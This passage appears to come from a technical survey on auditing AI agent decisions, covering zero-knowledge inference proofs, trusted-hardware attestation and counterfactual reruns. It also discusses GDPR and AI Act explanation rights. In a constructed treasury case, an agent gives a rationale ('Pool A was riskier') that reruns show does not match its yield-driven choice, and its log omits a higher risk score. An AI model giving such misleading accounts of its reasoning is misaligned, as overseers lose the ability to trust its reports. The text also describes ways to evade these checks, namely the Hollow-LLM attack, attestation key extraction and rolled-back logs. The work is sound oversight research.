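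Auditors also have to trust the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean with the same guarantee. The fast verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. In an important dispute, an auditor could run both.

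### Proofs that check only part of the work

NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the layers by hashes of their outputs. If the auditor verifies every layer, the chain covers the whole run. Several computers can prove different layers at once. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, but GPT-2's layers are 768 wide. The figure of about 14 minutes for all of GPT-2 is a projection that assumes a graphics processor.

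An auditor with little time could verify only some of a model's layers. Wang found that the half with the most influence on the output accounted for 62% to 86% of the models' total sensitivity to changes, about ten percentage points more than a random half. A provider who can predict which layers will be checked can cheat in the others, so Wang treats this as a way to save effort, not as a security guarantee.

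Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with random checks. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the run in a Merkle tree. The auditor picks a random output value and recalculates it from the values in the previous layer, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Checking unconnected values would be less effective because the differences between two models tend to appear in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

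This takes milliseconds where zkLLM takes minutes, but the formal guarantee covers only cases where the model is replaced by one that behaves very differently. The researchers tried to forge runs in several ways, including by swapping the scores of possible outputs. None escaped detection, though a cleverer forgery might. The opened values reveal information about the model, so the method is not zero-knowledge.

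*FlashProve-Next* samples blocks of computation from ordinary floating-point runs, so the provider does not have to serve a different version of the model. By default, it is designed to catch a provider when wrong blocks account for at least half of the compute. Each random sample then has at least an even chance of hitting a wrong block, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2^105. Even with 2^64 attempts, a provider would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping detection once.

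The same default lets a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. The default guarantee may be acceptable for a customer who suspects that a provider is saving money with a cheaper model. It is unsuitable for checking a payment instruction, where changing one token from "A" to "B" sends the money elsewhere. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes such small changes from its guarantee.

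The prototype in *FlashProve-Next* is also slow despite sampling. It took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Sable proved a complete run of a model about fifty times larger in 92.5 seconds. The two times are not directly comparable, because only *FlashProve-Next* hides the weights.

### Which weights did the proof use?

If the weights are secret, a valid proof shows that some weights match the commitment and produce this output, but not that they are the weights of the model the provider promised. A provider who can choose the weights freely could train a model that always recommends Pool B and then give a valid proof that the model recommended it.

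*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider could profit from this gap. The provider advertises a large model with a public architecture, but fills it with weights that make most of it do nothing. Each layer of a language model adds something to its input, so if the right weights are zero, the layer passes its input on unchanged. A model with 64 layers could contain 56 of these and only eight that change their input. The provider can also make a model look wider than it is, for instance by filling it with copies of a narrow model's weights.

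The provider answers customers by running only the small model inside the large architecture. When somebody demands a proof, the provider produces one for the large architecture. The proof is valid because the large model with these weights gives the same answer, but the customer has paid for a large model and received a small one.

The attack saves the most computation when the provider has to prove only a few answers. If every answer needs a proof that takes fifty times as much computation as the answer, running a smaller model saves little, though the provider can still charge the price of a large one.

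Closing this gap requires a link between the commitment and the promised model, which better proofs would not provide. Gong and colleagues limit their attack to secret weights without an outside reference. For open models, Solberg proposes a public registry containing the commitment to the weights and a hash of all other constants, including the lookup tables. Anyone can recompute both from the published model and the program that converts it to whole numbers. The provider under audit must never supply these reference values.

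For a closed model, an independent auditor could get access to the weights once, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would compute the commitment, examine and test the model, and sign a statement that connects the commitment to the model's name and test results. Later proofs would show that the provider was still using the model the auditor examined.

If the provider refuses any access, an evaluator can still ask for a proof with every test answer. The commitment then identifies the model that achieved those results, but doesn't show its true size. Knowing which model passed the tests is probably more useful to most customers than knowing its size, since a small model that passes the same tests may serve them just as well. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a similar use, in which an auditor confirms that the running model is the one that third parties evaluated. With either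 method, the provider has to publish the commitment before it gives the answers in dispute, because otherwise it could choose the weights to fit them.

### The treasury agent's two proofs

In the constructed treasury case, the operator can prove the risk score with little computation. Wang found that EZKL, a zero-knowledge proof tool for small models, took 19.3 seconds on an ordinary processor to produce a 26 KB proof for a small network. If the risk model is of similar size, the harness could obtain a proof before paying and still meet Policy T-4's ten-minute limit on the age of the data. The proof of the 0.27 risk score verifies, and because the risk model is public, the auditor can confirm that the commitment matches the right weights.

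For this audit, the proof adds little to a rerun, which gave the same result in less time. The proof would be more useful if the market data were confidential, because the operator could then prove the score without showing the auditor the data. The statement being proved would have to include the time of the data and the data supplier's signature. Otherwise the operator could produce a valid proof from old or invented prices.

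The planner's run is far more expensive to prove. If the planner were an open model the size of Qwen2.5-32B with 4,096 tokens of text, Sable would need about a minute and a half to prove the run on a graphics processor with tens of gigabytes of memory. The proof would cost 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a payment of $48,000. Proving all 2,400 of the agent's daily actions, with runs of that length, would cost about $154 a day and occupy nearly three such processors, so it makes more sense to prove only the runs that lead to large payments.

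The operator would also have had to run the planner using whole-number arithmetic on 3 June. If it used ordinary software, no exact proof of that run is possible now. If the planner is a closed model, only its provider could have produced the proof, and according to Ticong, Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services. FlashProve's 1,024-token limit would also be too low for an agent that reads web pages before it pays. Even a complete proof of the planner's run would not show why it preferred Pool B, and proofs about explanations are also limited.

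The valid proof of 0.27 also doesn't reveal the earlier score of 0.34 that the agent's log omitted, because it covers only one calculation. The risk service could use a committed copy of its request log to prove a broader statement, such as the highest score it returned for Pool B between 13:52 and 14:02, without revealing other customers' requests. That proof would not cover any requests missing from the log.

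## Verifying a computation with trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where a program runs isolated from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never receives, and detects changes to that memory. It can also sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the code loaded there. An auditor can then check a large model's run without repeating it or needing the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof, but has to trust the hardware.

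In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Recent Nvidia graphics processors extend this protection to the chips that perform most of a language model's computation.

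### Attestation step by step

Suppose the operator in the constructed treasury case had run the published risk model inside a TEE. An auditor could check the score of 0.27 as follows.

1. **Measured code.** The hardware hashes the software as it loads. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a platform called Omega that does this in a chain. The hardware measures a small monitor program before launch, the monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the next component, with a new hash at each stage.
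2. **A key in the chip.** The operator must not be able to copy the key that signs these hashes. Nvidia states that it fuses a private key into each of its current processors during manufacture and that no software can read it.
3. **A signed quote.** The processor signs a short document, the *quote*. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, an AI company's account of an experiment with Intel's TDX, lists its main contents: the hash of the virtual machine and its starting parameters, a field that the program fills in itself, the state of the hardware and its firmware, and a chain of signatures leading to Intel's public key. A graphics processor supplies its own report. Intel runs a service that checks the TDX quote and forwards the other report to Nvidia.
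4. **Comparison with a published build.** The auditor compiles the published source code, hashes the result and compares it with the quote. This requires a *reproducible build*, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Without one, the auditor has to trust whoever compiled the program.
5. **Binding to one input and output.** A matching hash shows which program was loaded, but not what it computed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) therefore puts a hash of the user's input and the agent's response into each quote and requests a new quote for every input. Omega's report also covers the model, the data, the policies and a *nonce*, a number from the user that prevents the operator from presenting an old report as new.

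For the risk score, the hash would have to cover the pool, the market data and its timestamp, and the result. A nonce doesn't help an auditor who checks the quote months later. The program could instead include the hash of the latest block on the blockchain, which nobody could have known earlier, and the operator could anchor the quote immediately. Together, the block and the anchor would show roughly when the processor signed the quote.

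In some designs, "attestation" means a much weaker check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates agents from several organisations. A monitor compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, but it runs in the same process as the agent, and no hardware signs the result. The check can catch an accidental change, but an operator who controls the process can also change the monitor.

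### What it costs on current graphics processors

Manufacturers call this protection confidential computing. It encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors, and among the graphics processors. It hardly slows their arithmetic, so the overall slowdown depends on how much the chips communicate.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine's performance with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid's employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in low overhead, but they also report unfavorable results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests an older GPU for Anonym, part of Mozilla. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tests the same type of GPU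 while repeatedly switching between models.

| Hardware and task | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 229-billion-parameter model, replies of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, same model, replies of 256 tokens | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, training on eight processors | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
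| H100, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| H100, switching between models | 31% to 41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

The H100 figures are converted from published results. The Mozilla paper reports drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them as percentages of the slower, protected speed. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that the unprotected machine was 45% to 70% faster than the protected one.

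The loss of 34% to 39% comes mainly from the software. It normally reads back one token while the graphics processor computes the next, but the encrypted connection prevents this overlap. With patches that restore it, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of around 1% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Switching between models remains slow because each new set of weights has to cross the encrypted connection.

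An agent that reads long web pages and then writes a short payment instruction is closest to the second row, so 14% is a more realistic estimate for it than 1.5%. Users also notice the delay before the first token, which was 22% to 28% longer in the Mozilla test. These delays are still tiny compared with that of a full cryptographic proof, which takes at least 40 times as long as the run itself with the fastest recent systems and more than a thousand times as long with older ones. However, Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, and a system that requests a quote for every reply adds that time to each one.

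Google Cloud rents out the type of machine that Mozilla tested. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS also market confidential computing for AI. Phala offers attested servers for AI and blockchain applications. The treasury's operator could run an open model as the planner on rented machines and obtain attestation quotes for it. If the planner is a closed model, only its provider can run it in a TEE and obtain quotes. A TEE that the operator put around the harness would cover only the harness, because the model's replies would still come from outside.

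### What the auditor trusts instead of the operator

| What the auditor trusts | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's design | The operator reads or changes the protected memory |
| The maker's signing keys and certificates | Someone signs quotes for code that never ran |
| The physical security of the machine | Someone with access to it extracts its keys |
| A reproducible build that somebody has examined | The hash matches a program with a hidden fault |

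In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from current processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protections still do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. CyberInsider reports that Nvidia also acknowledged the findings and that all three companies were considering changes, which seems to conflict with AMD's notice. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

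The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and relies on that company to guard the building. It is much less reassuring when the operator being audited owns the machine, because the operator then has unlimited physical access to it. With an extracted key, the treasury's operator could run any program and sign a quote for the published risk model, and the auditor could not tell the difference. Such a quote is therefore not independent evidence against the machine's owner, though it still makes casual cheating harder, since extracting a key takes far more skill than editing a log file.

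Some attacks don't require physical access. In 2026, Tom's Hardware described a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports. AMD does fix flaws that a host can exploit through software, and its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces one such fix. The auditor should therefore check whether the firmware version in a quote had a known flaw on the day of the payment. Forgery is less likely if the operator anchored the quote before anyone discovered the flaw.

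Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, distinguishes between the party that deploys the protected software, the party that runs the host system and the party that owns the hardware. A quote is stronger evidence if the audited operator only deploys the software. But an ordinary quote does not show where the machine is or who owns it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second signature that ties the software to a known data centre. This assumes that a large provider would not risk its reputation by tampering with its own servers.

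According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, Intel has announced a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Flashbots has added a check for machines in Google Cloud to its own software. Phala, which sells access to its servers, says that users can verify the data centre of each one. None of this would satisfy an auditor who suspects the data centre's owner. Ansari likewise found that none of the mechanisms he reviewed was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

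### A gateway that is hard to bypass

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their Flight Recorder. A TEE can narrow this gap if the agent can act only through attested code. In *Proof-of-Guardrail*, a published wrapper program runs in the TEE and passes on the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The developer loads the agent into the wrapper as a secret input, so outsiders can check the wrapper without seeing the agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes Omega, which checks each tool call against a policy inside the TEE before the call goes out.

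For the treasury, such a gateway would generate the private key for the organisation's blockchain address inside the TEE and never release it. Its published code would request the risk scores, log each one, apply the agreed rule about the highest score, and only then sign a payment. If the call at 13:58 had gone through this gateway, the log would contain the 0.34 score and the gateway would not have signed the transfer at 14:02.

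An operator could still get around some of these protections. Someone could query the risk service from another computer, and only the service's log would show it. The gateway also has to store its log on a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could restart the gateway with an older copy of the log that lacks the latest entries. Frequent anchoring would expose the missing entries. Finally, a gateway with a faulty policy check would still produce valid quotes, because a quote verifies which code is running, not whether that code is correct.

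Salfeld-Nebgen also allows attestation for a single condition of an action. If the condition depends on a calculation, the agent can run approved code in a TEE and submit the attestation to the hub that authorises the action. The hub compares the attestation with the registered hash of the audited code. For example, a treasury hub could accept a risk score only with an attestation for the published model.

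### Showing that no person held the keys

The blockchain shows that the treasury's key signed the transfer to Pool B, but an employee with a copy of that key could have sent the money by hand. To attribute the transfer to the agent, the auditor needs evidence that nobody else could use the key.

Developers from Nous Research, Flashbots and a project called Teleport tried to produce such evidence with *tee_hee*, an agent with its own Twitter account that launched on 29 October 2024, according to Phala. The developers gave a program running in a TEE the login details for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery option, then replaced the password with one it had generated. It did the same with the Twitter account, linked that account to the email address, and removed all phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.

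Right after the password change, the program obtained a quote with the account's name in the free field. The published code produces such a quote only after the password has been changed, so anyone who checked the quote against the code had good evidence that the developers could no longer log in. The program also generated an Ethereum key that never left the TEE.

The experiment did not show that the posts were free of human influence. The language model ran outside the TEE, and the developers explicitly trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers, to return the model's real output. Someone at OpenRouter could have written the posts without changing anything in the quote. The developers had also written the program and could switch off the machine. Twitter and the email provider still controlled their own services, so either could presumably have reset a password.

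The evidence was also temporary, because the program released the login details to an administrator after seven days. It was harder to check because the published account has "TODO" in place of the links to the quote, the container image and the virtual machine image, though its closing lines point readers to the code and the measurement.

Nous Research concludes that an agent without such an attestation is only "a sophisticated puppet". This goes too far, because an agent can act without human control even if nobody can prove it, and an attested program can follow a script that a person wrote. The argument that zero-knowledge proofs could not replace the TEE here is better, since such a proof can show that a calculation is correct but not that nobody kept a copy of a password. Splitting a key among several parties is another option, provided they don't collude.

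The treasury could use the same method with fewer outside dependencies, because no email provider or platform can reset a blockchain key. The gateway would include its new address in the quote before anyone sent money there. Any later payment from that address must have gone through the gateway's code, unless someone broke the TEE. To rule out a person typing the instruction, the quote would also have to cover the harness and the planner, and the code would have to accept payment requests only from them.

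### When hardware is the better choice

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, compares trusted hardware, open challenges and cryptographic proofs by how much trust they require, how much computation they add and how ready they are for use. Hardware is the fastest of the three, because it can run a large model with ordinary floating-point software and the result is available without a challenge window. It also suits models with secret weights, although a hash of those weights can only identify the model if there is an outside reference to compare it with.

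A TEE in an independent data centre would probably be the most practical choice for the treasury's planner. The risk model is small and public, so rerunning it is cheaper and requires no trust in Intel or Nvidia. If the operator insists on using its own servers, a depositor in Pool B has little reason to accept attestation quotes from them, and the risk service's log remains the better evidence.

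## Testing an agent's explanation

Even a complete record of verified computations would not show the treasurer why the planner chose Pool B. The agent's stated reason was that Pool A was riskier, and an auditor can test that reason. But "explanation" can mean several things, and evidence that supports one kind of explanation may be irrelevant to another.

### Rationale, derivation and causal account

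A *rationale* is the reason an agent states in its own words, before or after it acts. A *derivation* shows that a conclusion follows from recorded facts and a stated rule. A *causal account* identifies which parts of the input would have changed the agent's choice if they had been different.

| Explanation | Constructed treasury case | Evidence that checks it | What stays open if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
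| Rationale | "Pool A was riskier" | A log entry for each fact it mentions | Whether that fact influenced the choice |
| Derivation | T-4 allowed the payment, given $48,000, a score of 0.27 and the time of the data | A second evaluation of the rule on the recorded facts | Whether the facts are true and complete; why the agent proposed this payment |
| Causal account | A higher advertised yield led the planner to Pool B | Reruns of the decision with one factor changed | What happened in one particular run |

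*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on Miller's 2019 survey of what people look for in an explanation, which includes one definition of explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". A causal account fits this definition, and so does a derivation if software made the decision by applying the rule. A rationale is presented as fitting it but may not. The framework also treats explanation as a conversation in which the listener judges whether the answer is sufficient. Auditors should be wary of that test, because a false answer can satisfy a listener. The treasurer relied on the sentence about Pool A, which is short, relevant and easy to believe.

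Derivations are the easiest to check if developers plan for them. In an example by Salfeld-Nebgen, an agent may release software only if the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved it, no review comment is unresolved, and a scan has found no serious vulnerability. Separate services sign these facts. The same facts always lead to the same decision, so anyone with the signed statements can evaluate the policy again. However, Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can meet every condition and still act for the wrong reason, or split a harmful goal into steps that the policy permits one by one.

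### Checking the facts and the rule

An auditor can start with the two cheap checks, because a rationale that misstates the facts has already failed.

The auditor splits the rationale into factual statements and looks for a log entry that supports each one. The entry must also have been in the planner's input before the choice, because a score that arrived later cannot have been the reason for it, even if the score is correct. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend linking each intention an agent states to the matching action and tool result, and pointing out any difference between what the agent said and what it did.

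The explanation "I chose Pool B because Pool A was riskier" contains two claims, that Pool A had the higher risk score and that this influenced the agent's choice. Only the first can be checked against a log entry. In the constructed case, the agent's log has a score for Pool A that is higher than Pool B's recorded score of 0.27, so the first claim is true of the recorded scores. However, Pool B's earlier score of 0.34 is missing from the log. If Pool A's score was between 0.27 and 0.34, Pool A was riskier than Pool B by the later reading but safer by the earlier one.

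The auditor then evaluates T-4 again using the facts in the agent's log and gets "allow", the verdict the harness recorded. When the auditor includes the 0.34 from the risk service's log, the transfer breaks the policy. The harness therefore applied the rule correctly but to an incomplete set of facts, and a derivation alone cannot show that facts are missing. The derivation also does not explain why the agent preferred Pool B, because T-4 permits a payment to any destination that meets its conditions.

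### Rerunning the choice with one factor changed

The claim about influence needs an experiment:

1. Restore the planner's full input as it stood just before the choice, including hidden instructions, tool results and web pages. Use the same model version and settings.
2. Disconnect the payment tool and replay the saved results of the other tools, so that no rerun sends money or picks up new data.
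3. Decide which factors to change, how many reruns to make and what result would count against the rationale.
4. Run the unchanged input many times with new random seeds, because the same input can lead to different choices.
5. Change one factor wherever it appears in the input, and run that version equally often.
6. Compare how often the planner makes the original choice.

In the constructed case, Pool B had the lower risk score and the higher advertised yield. The auditor reruns the agent 200 times with the original input, 200 times with the two risk scores swapped, and 200 times with the two yields swapped.

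| Input | Planner picks Pool B | Fall in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 184 of 200 (92%) | – | – |
| Risk scores swapped | 176 of 200 (88%) | 4 | About −2 to 10 |
| Yields swapped | 38 of 200 (19%) | 73 | About 66 to 80 |

The interval shows how much of the difference could be due to chance. If `p` and `q` are the two shares and `n` is the number of reruns of each version, it is

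`(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)`

For the risk scores, this gives 4 points plus or minus about 6. With only 20 reruns of each version, the margin would be about 19 points, too wide to rule out a substantial effect.

If the planner had chosen Pool B for its lower risk, swapping the pools' risk scores should have moved most of the choices to Pool A. The swap moved them by about 10 points at most, and possibly not at all, so the stated reason does not explain the choices. Swapping the yields reversed the usual choice, which shows that the planner had mostly followed the advertised return, although the treasurer thought it had put safety first.

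Despite this result, the planner may still treat risk as a limit and choose by yield among the pools that seem safe enough. The auditor could test this by raising Pool B's score far above 0.30 and leaving everything else unchanged.

Such experiments are easy to get wrong. If Pool B's website calls the pool "low-risk" and the auditor swaps only the numbers, the planner receives contradictory information. An auditor who tests many factors will also find some that seem to matter by chance, about one in twenty at this level of confidence, and so needs to confirm a surprising result with new reruns. Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. If a low score and a high yield were each enough to make the planner choose Pool B, swapping only one would not change the choice, and the auditor would have to swap both to see an effect.

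Restoring the input just before the choice tests only the last step. Something on Pool B's website may have affected which pages the agent opened earlier, and every rerun then includes those pages. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that "what if" questions about agents should also cover alternative plans and tool calls. An auditor can restart the agent from an earlier point, but the agent may then request data that nobody saved, which simulated tools would have to supply.

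### What the reruns leave open about 3 June

The reruns measure how the planner tends to choose with this input, but the transfer came from a single run. With the yields swapped, the planner still picked Pool B in 38 of 200 reruns, so the run on 3 June might have picked Pool B even if the yields had been swapped.

The counts limit the probability that the yield made the difference. Suppose each random seed leads to one fixed choice for each version of the input. With the original input, 184 of 200 seeds lead to Pool B. After the swap, 38 seeds lead to Pool B and 162 lead to Pool A. At most 38 of the original 184 therefore stayed with Pool B, so at least 146 (79%) changed to Pool A. No more than 162 (88%) can have changed, because only 162 seeds lead to Pool A after the swap. If the run on 3 June was typical and the counts are free of sampling error, the probability is between 79% and 88%.

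If the operator kept the seed from 14:02, the auditor can rerun the agent with that seed and the yields swapped. The result is fragile because changing the input usually changes the wording, and the same random numbers then apply to different words.

The reruns also depend on the saved input being complete. If the planner had picked Pool B in only 20 of the 200 unchanged reruns, the auditor would suspect that some input was missing or that another model had made the choice. It picked Pool B in 184, so the auditor has no such reason for suspicion. This does not prove that the input is complete, because a missing instruction could also have pushed the planner towards Pool B.

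If the provider has since replaced the model, reruns test the new model rather than the one that made the decision. An operator that does the reruns itself can repeat them until the counts look better, so the auditor should choose the seeds and receive every result.

### Looking for faults in the log

Chaduvula and colleagues tested a method that needs no reruns. They had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and GPT-4.1 attempt 33 web research tasks. Without being told which runs had succeeded, GPT-5 then read each log and flagged faults in six categories, including choosing the wrong tool and losing track of the task's current state.

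In the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged poor state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. Flags for incorrect tool use were more common in successful runs, perhaps because those agents attempted more. Only two of the web tasks succeeded, too few for a useful comparison.

Even the airline result is imprecise. The percentages correspond to 19 failed and 31 successful runs, although the paper's overview lists 22 and 28. With so few runs, the 33-point gap in state-tracking flags has a 95% interval of about 7 to 60 points.

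An investigator can use this method to find the step where something went wrong. But Chaduvula and colleagues didn't change any of the agents' inputs, so their figures show which faults accompany failure, not what caused it. Someone reading the log would also have had little reason to flag the Pool B rationale, because the scores in the agent's log support it.

The same study examined two older methods, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. When the researchers slightly altered job advertisements, the ranking of the most important words stayed similar for a simple classifier (correlation 0.86) but less so for a small neural network (0.61). This test measures only how stable the ranking is, so a ranking that scores well can still be wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues also applied SHAP to the airline flags to see which ones best predicted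 success, but they acknowledge that the result does not identify what caused a particular run to fail.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

An auditor can run these tests only if somebody saved the rationale together with the input and the tool results. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a record for this purpose, the *Minimal Explanation Packet* (MEP), with three parts. For the Pool B transfer, it might look like this:

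| Part | Constructed content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent's sentence about Pool A |
| Evidence and context | The planner's full input, both pools' scores and yields, the tool calls, and T-4 with its version |
| Verification | T-4 gives "allow" on the agent's log and a breach once the risk service's log is added; Pool B chosen in 184, 176 and 38 of 200 reruns |

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, describe a more detailed version with six components:

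- a summary of the plan, including rejected alternatives;
- references to the sources, with hashes;
- the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and errors;
- any policy rules that the action triggered, and differences in how the system treats groups of people;
- signatures and timestamps;
- estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps.

Software checks the packet before it releases the decision. The signatures must be valid, the hashes must match the log, the plan must agree with the logged steps to a set degree, and differences between groups must stay below a limit. If the packet fails, the software alerts a person and reverses the action.

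Raza and colleagues state that they have not tested the design in a deployed system or with users. The packet for the Pool B transfer would probably have passed the design's checks. Its hashes would match a log that lacks the 0.34, and the plan to pay Pool B would agree with the payment. In their example record, only the agent and the operator sign the packet. None of the checks compares the stated reason with what influenced the choice. Because software cannot reverse a blockchain payment, such a comparison would have to come first, and T-4's ten-minute limit on the age of the data leaves little time for hundreds of reruns.

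The three-part version is more useful to an auditor because it has a place for later test results. Either version would work best as a list of what to save in advance.

### Proving an explanation from a secret model

Reruns require access to the model, which a company may refuse. A bank that rejects a loan application has a motive to give an explanation that is hard to contest. It could make the decision with one model and compute the explanation with another. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this.

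Their system relies on LIME, which works like a small set of reruns:

1. Make several hundred variants of the applicant's data by changing the values slightly at random.
2. Get the model's decision for each variant.
3. Find a simple weighted sum of the factors, such as income and age, that reproduces these decisions as closely as possible. Variants closer to the real applicant usually count for more.
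4. Report the factors with the largest weights as the explanation.

The bank commits to its model before any applications arrive. It then gives each applicant a decision, an explanation and a proof that the explanation came from the committed model. The random variants depend on two numbers, one that the bank has also committed to and one from the applicant, so the bank can't pick variants that make it look good. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.

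The proof shows that the reported weighted sum is close to the best possible one, because proving every step of the search for the best sum would be slow. A related calculation, the dual problem, gives a lower limit on the error of any such sum, and the reported sum's error must be only slightly above that limit.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets about income and credit, using 300 variants per explanation. On a server with 64 processors, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. LIME is weaker when an applicant is far from the borderline, because every variant gets the same decision. A version that first searches for the nearest point with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes per proof.

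The neural networks in these tests had two layers of 16 units each and fewer than a thousand parameters. A language model that plans payments has billions, and its input is text rather than a short list of numbers. For a planner with 32 billion parameters, Sable would take about 15 hours to prove the treasury auditor's 600 reruns. Sable also does not keep the weights secret.

A valid ExpProof proof also does not show that the explanation is faithful to the model. LIME's weighted sum only approximates the model near one applicant. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while its LIME explanations look harmless. The proof would still be valid, because the bank would have computed the misleading explanation correctly. Ruling this out would require evidence about how the bank trained the model.

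### The legal right to an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in Case C-203/22 (full judgment in the legal database BAILII).

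An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she received, the company must explain the difference. Even if the system is complicated, the company must give an explanation that is concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough.

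The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this point. Rerunning an agent with changed inputs provides this kind of information.

The Vienna court that referred the case wanted the customer to be able to check the explanation. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, the values it assigned to her data, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require such a list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Countries cannot rule out access in advance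 whenever trade secrets are at stake. A thorough test of a secret model would therefore probably take place before an authority or a court.

A company cannot avoid the duty just by leaving the last step to someone else. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the Court's 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that scores applicants for a lender.

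*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements. They can request these from the organisation using the system. The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require a solely automated decision, so it can apply when a person approved the agent's proposal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

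It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, including the logging duties. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* still keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so the postponement does not cover it directly. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

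An untested rationale is a poor way to meet either duty. The sentence about Pool A is concise, clear and consistent with the agent's log, but the reruns indicate that it does not describe what the planner did. If a formula makes the decision, a plain-language derivation would probably satisfy the GDPR duty, especially if it includes which changes in the person's data would have altered the result.

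If a language model makes the decision, there may be no rule to restate. An explanation based on reruns then comes closest to what the Court suggested. For example, the company could tell an applicant that the agent would nearly always have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. The company would still have to describe the procedure, including which data the agent used. For Article 86, it would also need records of what the agent proposed and what a person decided, because reruns do not show the system's role in the wider procedure.

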